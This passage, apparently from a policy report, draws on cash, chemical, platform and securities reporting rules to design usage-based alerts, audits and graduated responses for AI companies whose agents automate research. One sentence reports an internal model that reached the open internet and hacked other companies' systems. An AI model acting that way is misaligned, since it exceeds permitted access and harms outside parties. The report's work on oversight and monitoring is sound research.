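The reports can be useful even if few are used, because nobody knows in advance which names will matter. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of law enforcement agencies called them important to their work. However, 90% could instead have used suspicious activity reports, which banks file when a transaction looks like a possible crime, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

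Cash reports rarely start new cases. IRS criminal investigators traced about 35 cases a year to them from 2020 to 2022, roughly one for every half a million reports filed. Few other agencies keep such a count. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports a 98% conviction rate in IRS cases that used bank filings, but that rate covers several kinds of filing and doesn't show how many convictions depended on cash reports.

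An AI usage alert would serve a different purpose, which is to make officials start looking. Six companies reporting monthly would also send only 72 reports a year, few enough for officials to read them all. The cash form is more relevant as a warning against asking for too much in each report. It has 57 fields, and about three quarters of agencies rarely or never use the one for a customer's industry code. A government could easily ask AI companies for dozens of breakdowns that nobody reads, so it should check every year which figures its staff have used and drop the rest.

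### A threshold unchanged for half a century

If the Treasury had adjusted the 1972 threshold of $10,000 for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%.

GAO found that most bankers it interviewed wanted a higher reporting threshold, but an estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought raising it would harm their work. The agencies that benefit from the reports don't pay for them, so they have little reason to accept fewer. Congress told the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but the review was still unfinished in July 2024.

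Pressure to raise the threshold grew in 2026. In January, a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill that would raise it to $30,000 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The bill would also adjust the amount for consumer prices every five years (Loudermilk, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1799*). In July, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that the Treasury might act but had left the change out of a related proposal. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that higher thresholds were under consideration, along with allowances for how long a bank has known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

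Over 51 years, inflation cut the real value of the cash reporting threshold to a seventh of what it was. A fixed AI usage limit would go out of date much faster. It would also be harder to index, because nobody publishes an equivalent of the monthly consumer price index for how much research an hour of agent time achieves.

FinCEN has been quicker to set special thresholds for particular places. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* describes a September 2025 order that required money services businesses, such as currency exchangers, along parts of the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, up from an earlier threshold of $200. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a further order a year later for businesses in Texas and New Mexico. Singling out money services businesses makes some sense, because investigators opened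 nearly 10% of their recent reports in 2023, compared with less than 3% of those from banks. An AI law could similarly let an agency lower one company's threshold for a few months if that company's figures looked unusual.

### Structuring

Someone with $18,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, and neither deposit would trigger a report. Splitting the money to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring, even if the money was earned legally.

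Since 1987, banks have also had to add up a person's cash transactions within a day, including those at different branches and cash machines, so two deposits of $6,000 on the same day count as $12,000. This rule applies without proof of what the customer intended, and the criminal offence covers what it misses, such as deposits on different days.

Structuring, or splitting a transaction to stay below the reporting threshold, is common. Financial firms filed more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports about apparent structuring in 2023. Many officials told GAO that the cash rule is valuable partly because criminals who avoid a cash report this way often trigger a suspicious activity report instead. But some customers split a deposit only because they don't like giving a bank their personal details, so structuring is weak evidence of another crime.

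The rule for adding up transactions creates its own problems. Banks disagree about when they must start recording who brought in the cash. Some start at $500, while others wait until a transaction passes $10,000. One bank found that a single report could cover more than 750 people and businesses, which makes the money difficult to trace.

An AI rule would need both defences. The simpler one would add together the agents of a company, its affiliates and any contractors working on its models, across all platforms. A separate ban could cover arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid an alert, but it should not cover a company that really does run fewer agents. The combined figure should include a breakdown by affiliate, or officials would have the same trouble as investigators reading a report on 750 parties.

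### Chemical limits that depend on the hazard

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires industrial sites to report to its Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) if they have at least ten full-time employees or the equivalent, belong to a listed industry and exceed a threshold for a listed chemical. Sites file by July 1 for the previous calendar year, and EPA publishes the data, according to its *Reporting for TRI Facilities*.

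According to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, a compliance information service, the threshold depends on how much of a chemical a site handles, not how much it releases. A factory that processes 30,000 pounds of a solvent and releases almost none still has to report. This makes sense because a site can calculate how much it handles from its purchase and production records, but often has to estimate its releases. Sites that meet the threshold then report their releases, which are what the public cares about.

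This is the closest parallel to a usage-based alert. Agent running time, which is easy to measure, could trigger a report containing the evidence about acceleration that is harder to gather. Usage would then only need to be a reasonable sign that a report is worth having.

Each chemical and each kind of activity has its own reporting threshold. A site could process 24,000 pounds of a chemical and otherwise use another 9,000, a total of 33,000 pounds, without reporting. Separate thresholds for code, compute and agents would leave similar gaps.

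Reporting thresholds are much lower for toxins that persist in the environment and build up in living things. For lead, EPA concluded that the usual thresholds would leave the public without important information. The threshold is now 100 pounds for most lead, 10 pounds for mercury and a tenth of a gram for dioxins. Sites can normally ignore a chemical that makes up a very small part of a mixture, but EPA (2026) doesn't allow this for chemicals of special concern.

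By analogy, an AI rule could set a lower reporting threshold for agents that choose research directions than for agents that fix bugs. Laboratories can measure how long a chemical persists and how much of it builds up in fish, but nobody has comparable measurements of how much different kinds of AI work speed up research. A detailed scale of thresholds would therefore be mostly guesswork.

The ten-employee minimum spares small firms paperwork, but it would be a mistake in an AI rule because a company that had automated nearly all its research might have very few employees.

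De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared air emissions reported to the inventory with readings from government monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always match drops in the measured concentrations. They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers, which in many natural datasets are low far more often than high. The figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some sites were reporting inaccurately. The test doesn't show whether those sites were lying or estimating badly.

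The thresholds also distort the totals. When a site's use of a chemical drops from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its releases disappear from the inventory even though its use has barely changed. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that such drops could account for up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts. An AI company that drops below a threshold should therefore keep reporting for a while, so that officials can tell a small reduction from a large one.

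### Who counts as a user

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These services have to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. Companies count their own users and publish the figure every six months, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can use other information to decide which services to designate as "very large".

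The legal term for a user is an "active recipient". According to Garot, in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, it covers anyone who sees material the platform hosts for others, even someone who has no account and buys nothing. Platforms should leave out bots where possible and avoid counting the same person twice. The shortest visit that counts can be from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service.

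The German fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation. It sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, but only the second activity makes it an online platform under the law. Zalando used the value of those sellers' sales to estimate that about 30 million people used the part of the site open to them. The Commission counted all of the site's more than 83 million users.

The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025. The Court's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), explains that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products. Some product pages looked the same whoever the seller was, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing details such as a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as having seen those products.

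If a company can separate its users by feature, the count covers fewer of them. WhatsApp is mainly a private messaging service, but the European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Platform based on its Channels feature, which people use to broadcast to the public (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026).

The Zalando principle would suit AI usage well. If a company could not show which experiments its agents had launched, the rule could attribute all of them to agents, which would give the company a good reason to keep better records. The Court also accepted that a broad definition may lead some platforms to overcount, because the count only determines whether they are above the threshold, whereas undercounting would defeat the law's purpose. Overcounting could also be acceptable for an alert that leads only to questions.

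Overcounting matters more when consequences depend on the count. The Commission charges designated services a yearly fee based partly on their user numbers. For Meta and TikTok, it estimated those numbers with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb (General Court of the European Union, *TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025). The Court allowed the use of outside estimates but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had put the counting method in the wrong kind of legal document. The decisions stay in effect for up to a year after the judgments become final (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). An AI law should therefore settle the counting method, and who may change it, before the first alert is due.

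A threshold can also reduce what companies reveal. The General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) notes that Amazon published only that it had more than 45 million users. The messaging service Telegram declared 41 million in February 2024. In its next update, it said only that it had "significantly less than 45 million", according to NV (2024). Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reports that Commission researchers tried to work out the true number. The Commission later told the European Parliament that it had not designated Telegram. AI companies should have to report the number itself, not just whether it exceeds the threshold.

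A change to a product can also disrupt the count. Under a companion law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission identified business users of Meta's Marketplace partly by their listings. At the end of July 2023, Meta limited how many listings each user could publish, and this criterion no longer worked. The General Court annulled Marketplace's designation in June 2026, partly because the Commission had relied on the previous three years' data and ignored the change, according to Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation*. The Commission can designate Marketplace again if its user numbers recover (Euronews, 2026). AI companies change their tools far more often, which is another reason to have them report under both the old and new methods for a while.

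The process is slow even without a dispute. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, when it had declared 159.1 million users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). That is three and a half times the threshold, so ChatGPT had presumably passed it much earlier. OpenAI then had four months to comply (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*). Agent use that doubled every month would grow 16-fold in those four months.

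### Large traders and records on request

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its large-trader rule in 2011, a year after a "flash crash" in which share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators had struggled to work out quickly who had traded what, because large traders often used several brokers.

A trader who reaches one of the volume limits has to register with the SEC and give each broker its identification number. The brokers attach the number to the trader's transactions and keep the records. The SEC can request these records, including data as recent as the previous day's trades. The trader updates its registration at least once a year but doesn't report every large trade.

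The rule adds purchases and sales together. Someone who buys 1.2 million shares in the morning and sells 900,000 in the afternoon has traded 2.1 million, which is over the daily limit, even though their holdings grew by only 300,000. The rule also combines accounts under common control and forbids traders to split accounts to avoid registering. A trader can become inactive only after a full calendar year below the limits.

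An AI version would require a company to register once its agents' running time passed a set level. The company would then keep logs linking each agent to a model, a project and an affiliate, and give them to officials on request. Because registration happens only once, the exact level would matter less than in a system of repeated alerts. Officials would also avoid accumulating a huge archive of unread logs.

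Providing records on request only works if officials know when to ask. The SEC can see prices move in public, so after a crash it knows which day's records to request. Research inside an AI company could speed up for months without any public sign. Records on request would therefore work best if companies also regularly reported a few figures that officials could use to decide when to look at the logs.

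Little public evidence shows how well the large-trader rule has worked. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a far larger system, the consolidated audit trail, which routinely collects data on orders and trades. This suggests the SEC did not think records supplied on request were enough to reconstruct market-wide activity.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

The best-known evidence that firms stay below size limits comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. These firms have to set up a works council and share profits with staff, for example. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found fewer than half as many with 50 employees as with 49.

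They estimated from this drop that the laws acted like a 2.3% tax on labour for firms above the line. The laws cost the country an estimated 3.4% of national output if wages could only partly adjust, or 1.3% if wages were fully flexible. Much of the harm comes from productive firms that stay small and from workers who end up in less productive ones.

Some French firms that seemed to stop growing at 49 employees may have under-reported their workforce. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared official records and found that the cluster of firms just below 50 was much weaker in social security data than in the headcounts that firms declared themselves. If under-reporting explains the gap, many firms had grown past the limit, and the true economic cost could be smaller than the 2016 estimate.

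How well the comparison applies to AI depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. A French firm that hires its fiftieth employee takes on costs that continue every year. A leading AI company would be unlikely to give up useful agents to avoid one confidential report, but it might if an alert could stop a training run. It might also keep its agents but change how it counts them, as some French firms seem to have done with their staff.

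### Few firms, fast change and an unclear unit

A rule for a handful of AI companies would cover far fewer reporters than most of these regimes. US banks file millions of cash reports, so regulators can't question every customer. With six companies, officials could visit each one and learn how its tools work. They could then use a more complicated metric than $10,000 in cash, provided each company documented its method. The danger is that each company would know exactly how a proposed definition affected it and could lobby for a more favorable one.

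Under the chemical inventory's timetable, the government may not receive data on a site's January activity until July of the following year, 18 months later. That delay is acceptable for a factory whose processes change slowly, but it is too long for an AI company whose agent use can double in a month or two.

The largest difference is in the unit being counted. Dollars, pounds and shares had agreed meanings before the reporting rules existed, but "online user" did not. Zalando's case over how to count users took more than two years to reach a judgment, which the company has appealed. An agent is even harder to define than a user, while hours of running time and chip use are closer to pounds and dollars in how clearly they are defined.

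In two of the regimes, a second party also keeps records. A bank reports its customer's cash transactions, and a broker keeps records of a trader's activity, so neither the customer nor the trader controls all the records. A cloud provider could do the same for an AI company that rents its chips, but it could see how many chips were in use more easily than whether an agent or a person was using them. A company that owns its data centres would have no such second party.

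## How a usage report would reach a government and be checked

An AI company could work out most usage figures from records it already keeps. Its version control system stores every code change and the account that submitted it. The cluster scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, logs what ran, on how many chips and for how long. Agents produce their own logs, and the finance department knows what the company spent on compute and salaries. It is harder to turn these records into a figure that is comparable from month to month.

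### Records, set-up time and secrets

The set-up times in the table are rough guesses for a company that has the records but no reporting system.

| Figure | Existing records | What the company must add | Time to a first figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | Version control | Reliable labels on agents' code; a list of the code that counts | Weeks | Little, since companies already publish it |
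| Agents' running time | Agent logs | Rules for idle time; coverage of every platform | Weeks | How heavily researchers rely on agents |
| Permission lists | Access controls and team policies | One list for the whole company | Weeks | Possible security weaknesses |
| Capital share | Accounts | A common definition of research spending | The next quarterly accounts | The basic structure of spending |
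| Breakdown of research compute | Scheduler logs | Software that sorts jobs by purpose | One to three months | Total resources and research productivity |
| Share of work at AL4 | Messages, documents, agent logs | A task list, a judge model and a check against staff ratings | Three to six months | What researchers are working on |

Chan and colleagues do not rate code share or agent counts. They rate capital share as highly feasible and moderately sensitive. They rate the compute breakdown as moderately to highly feasible and highly sensitive, and permission lists as moderately to highly feasible and moderately to highly sensitive. Tests of research ability have the best ratings, with high feasibility and low sensitivity, because companies already publish good scores.

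Ease of reporting is a poor reason to choose a metric. Capital share, for example, rises when a company trains a larger model, regardless of what its agents are doing. Agents' running time is more useful and still fairly easy to report. OpenAI already publishes a version of it, and HR records of staff by role would help a company estimate the human working time to compare it with.

Code share would be quicker to produce if agents labelled their code in a standard way. Chan and colleagues mention a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, the coding-tool company. The AL4 share takes longest to produce and raises a privacy problem. Anthropic's version draws on Slack messages, so a regulator who asked for the underlying evidence could receive employees' conversations as well as trade secrets.

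A compute figure reveals more to rivals as an absolute amount than as a percentage. If a company reports that agents use 10% of its research compute, a rival who sees the filing learns something about how the company works but not how large it is. If the company reports 400 units out of 4,000, the rival also learns its total research capacity. A series of rising thresholds set in absolute amounts would require companies to report those amounts, so the filings would have to be confidential.

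### The cost of testing instead

Capability tests reveal few secrets, but they take time and money. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model on tasks it already has, and creating new tasks takes far more work. As calculated earlier, 20 month-long tasks require 9,600 hours of expert work, or about $1.4 million at the $150 an hour METR paid developers in its first productivity trial.

Usage reporting could cost about as much to set up as a set of test tasks. If two engineers at each of six companies spent three months on it, and each engineer cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $1.5 million. After that, usage reporting should be much cheaper than testing, because the same software runs each month, though someone has to update it when the tools change. One set of test tasks can serve every company, but testers have to write longer tasks as models improve. A government could reasonably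 pay for the tests and leave companies to pay for their own usage reports.

### What the law requires about internal use

California's SB 53 provides the closest existing channel for usage reports. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of that risk, normally every three months. A company could comply without reporting any usage figures. If it concluded that faster research posed no catastrophic risk, its summary might not mention acceleration.

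New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework and reports of serious safety incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that both laws' frameworks cover internally deployed models, but that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. According to IFP, neither would even have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies' systems. A steady rise in agent use would be even less likely to prompt a report, since it isn't an incident.

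Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors mostly check what a company must report or has promised to do, so they may have little reason to check the logs of its AI agents unless the company must also report a usage figure.

In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show they comply with the AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities signatories should consider when they look for serious risks. This is closer to a capability-based trigger than a usage-based one. Signatories report on a model to the EU's AI Office by the time they put it on the market, which may be months after their own researchers start using it.

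IFP describes two bills in Congress that deal with internal use more directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, developers would periodically send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They would also have to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours and say whether it was associated with internal use.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The alert is based on capability, but the word "unprompted" could exclude most of the relevant cases. Nearly everything agents do at AI companies starts with a person's request, so a model could do half of a company's research on request without triggering a report.

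None of these laws or bills sets a level for code share, compute share or agent use. The SAFE AI Act draft might allow limits on the inputs to development, but it does not specify the numbers. The quickest way to create a usage-based alert would probably be to add a few figures to the summaries that companies already send to California, or would send to the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act. Companies would need to report those figures on a separate monthly schedule, though.

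### Public tracking or confidential filing

The main proposals differ on who should see the figures. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It says it will keep publishing in the meantime, while protecting security and proprietary information, but it does not specify which figures the law should require. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown over the same weekend in September.

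IFP also favours publication but would keep it voluntary. The information it lists as useful includes several usage figures, such as the ratio of compute for AI-designed experiments to compute for human-designed ones, and how often people review each type of task or intervene in it. It argues that most leading developers in the US and China probably already know the industry-wide technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial secrecy. It would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave.

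Voluntary publication would better inform the public, but it is a poor basis for an alert because a company could stop publishing a figure as soon as it became awkward.

Chan and colleagues prefer that companies report to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide aggregates, and Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes confidential filings. Aggregates protect secrets less well in a small industry. If six companies together run 500,000 agents, a company that runs 200,000 of them knows that the other five average 60,000. If only two companies report, each can calculate the other's figure exactly. A government would do better to collect each company's figures in confidence and publish rounded totals a few months later.

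Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators, an approach that relies more on people than on filings. Evaluators already working there would be familiar with the logs by the time a figure crossed a threshold, whereas a team that arrived after the alert would first have to learn how the company operates. But the plan is voluntary, so the company could change its terms or end it.

METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about the risks of AI systems escaping human control. Its terms for working with companies already include a useful safeguard. In METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also wants governments to collect their own evidence. In a 2025 submission to the US government, it recommended measuring how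 far leading developers had automated their research.

### Checking the figures

To verify a usage figure, an auditor first needs a fixed definition of it. The company could file a description of its method with its first report and keep the software that produces the figure, so that the auditor could rerun it on the same logs. For figures that depend on asking people, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data with a standard protocol.

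An auditor can check how a company labels its work by taking a sample. Suppose a company reports that agents launched 20% of its experiments. The auditor picks 400 experiments at random and reads the logs to determine whether an agent launched each one. If the company's figure is right, the agents' share of the sample will usually be between 16% and 24%. A share of 28% would be strong evidence of under-reporting.

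The auditor should sample compute differently, because a few jobs can use most of it. If one of the month's 1,000 jobs uses half of the chip-hours, a random sample of 100 jobs has a 10% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check all the largest jobs and sample the rest.

Sampling the logs can't find work that was never logged, so the auditor can also compare the logs with the company's physical capacity. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the scheduler's logs account for 6.3 million, the company has to explain the other 900,000, which could be idle time, repairs or agents running outside the scheduler.

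A contractor's chips would not appear in either number, but an employee might know about them. IFP notes that SB 53's whistleblower protections could apply when an employee reasonably believes that automated research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. Hiding agent use is hard to describe as a catastrophic danger in itself, but if the law required an accurate figure, an engineer who exposed a false one would have a much stronger claim to protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen those protections.

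### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best available example of how far an outside check can go without legal powers. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. One of the most useful facts was the date when most staff could first use each model, because it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. A usage report could include that date with almost no extra work.

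Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached any conclusion. A compute-share rule would depend on such checks, so a government would need the power to require them.

METR was free to publish its main conclusion about Anthropic's pace of progress, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. In a response quoted by Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that outsiders would find METR's conclusions harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could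 hurt Anthropic commercially and help its rivals speed up.

Redactions don't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR found that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report was about the risk from agents inside the companies, not the speed of research, which probably explains much of the difference. The best evidence that research has sped up is often a description of what made it faster, and competitors would want to know that.

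Evaluators may also see only what a company chooses to show them. For an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR received an unpublished supplement with some results of the company's internal monitoring for acceleration. An auditor with legal powers could ask for all the results.

METR's independence had limits too. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government auditor with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry about losing access, and could read the full evidence even if the public could not.

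Confidential evidence is still a weak basis for rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. She also worries that it is too early to talk about verification, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify.

Usage figures partly answer Cotra's objection. An auditor can use logs to check a claim like OpenAI's in August that agents ran for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. Judging whether research has doubled in speed is much harder, and readers will probably have to take some of that judgment on trust for as long as the evidence is commercially valuable. A law could limit that period by requiring companies to release the redacted passages after a year or two, when they would be less useful to rivals.

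### From questions to a pause

An alert could lead to anything from a few written questions to a halt in research. In a 2025 submission, METR asked the US government to prepare for several steps in between. It suggested thresholds based on scale for reporting and for outside oversight of safety plans, and a threshold based on capability for stronger security and other safeguards.

A similar scale could work for usage-based alerts:

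| Response | What might justify it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | One usage figure over its threshold | A few days of staff time |
| A meeting and access to logs | Answers that do not explain the rise | A few weeks of staff time, and some risk of leaks |
| An outside assessment | Several figures rising together, or usage and test scores rising together | About half a year of one person's work |
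| Extra safeguards, such as human approval for large experiments | An assessment that finds weak oversight or probable acceleration | Slower research |
| A required pause | Strong evidence of both acceleration and severe danger | Potentially hundreds of millions of dollars |

The estimate for an outside assessment is based on METR's work at Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about 11 weeks, or 28 person-weeks. At $500,000 per person per year, that would cost about $300,000. If OpenAI spends half of its planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026 on research, leaving that compute idle during a two-week pause would waste about $960 million.

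These costs are the main reason to pair an uncertain metric with a mild response. If only one alert in four reflected a real acceleration, a government that ordered an assessment after every alert would waste about $900,000 for each real case it found. If it ordered a two-week pause each time, it would waste nearly $3 billion. The actual loss from pauses would probably be smaller, because companies would find other uses for some of the chips, but it would still be far larger than the loss from assessments. A pause could be worth that much if the danger were great enough, but usage figures can't measure the danger.

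An assessment takes time, though, and agent use that doubled every month would grow about sixfold in 11 weeks. The government could therefore order the company to freeze its permission lists until the assessment was finished. Researchers could keep using their agents, but the company could not remove any requirement for human approval. This would stop the company from handing over more decisions to agents and would disrupt research far less than a pause.

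The government would also need people who could respond. IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation have 184 staff and a budget of at least $84 million a year, and that it place some of the staff inside the leading companies. If six companies each needed an assessment as large as METR's every quarter, the work would take about 15 full-time staff, or around 8% of the 184. Hiring people with the right skills would probably be harder than funding their positions.

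IFP suggests that stronger responses should move resources rather than simply stop work. The Center would publish guidelines that set risk thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would consider encouraging it to shift compute and researchers from automated research to safety work, society's defences or wider use of existing models. IFP argues that this plan should exist before it is needed, not that current automation justifies using it.

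Any restriction would have to cover an activity across all of a company's models, because when OpenAI's Astra restrictions freed compute, its researchers moved most of it to other models. A pause would also need a condition for ending it. A drop in agent use would be a poor condition, because use would fall as soon as the pause began, even if nothing had become safer.
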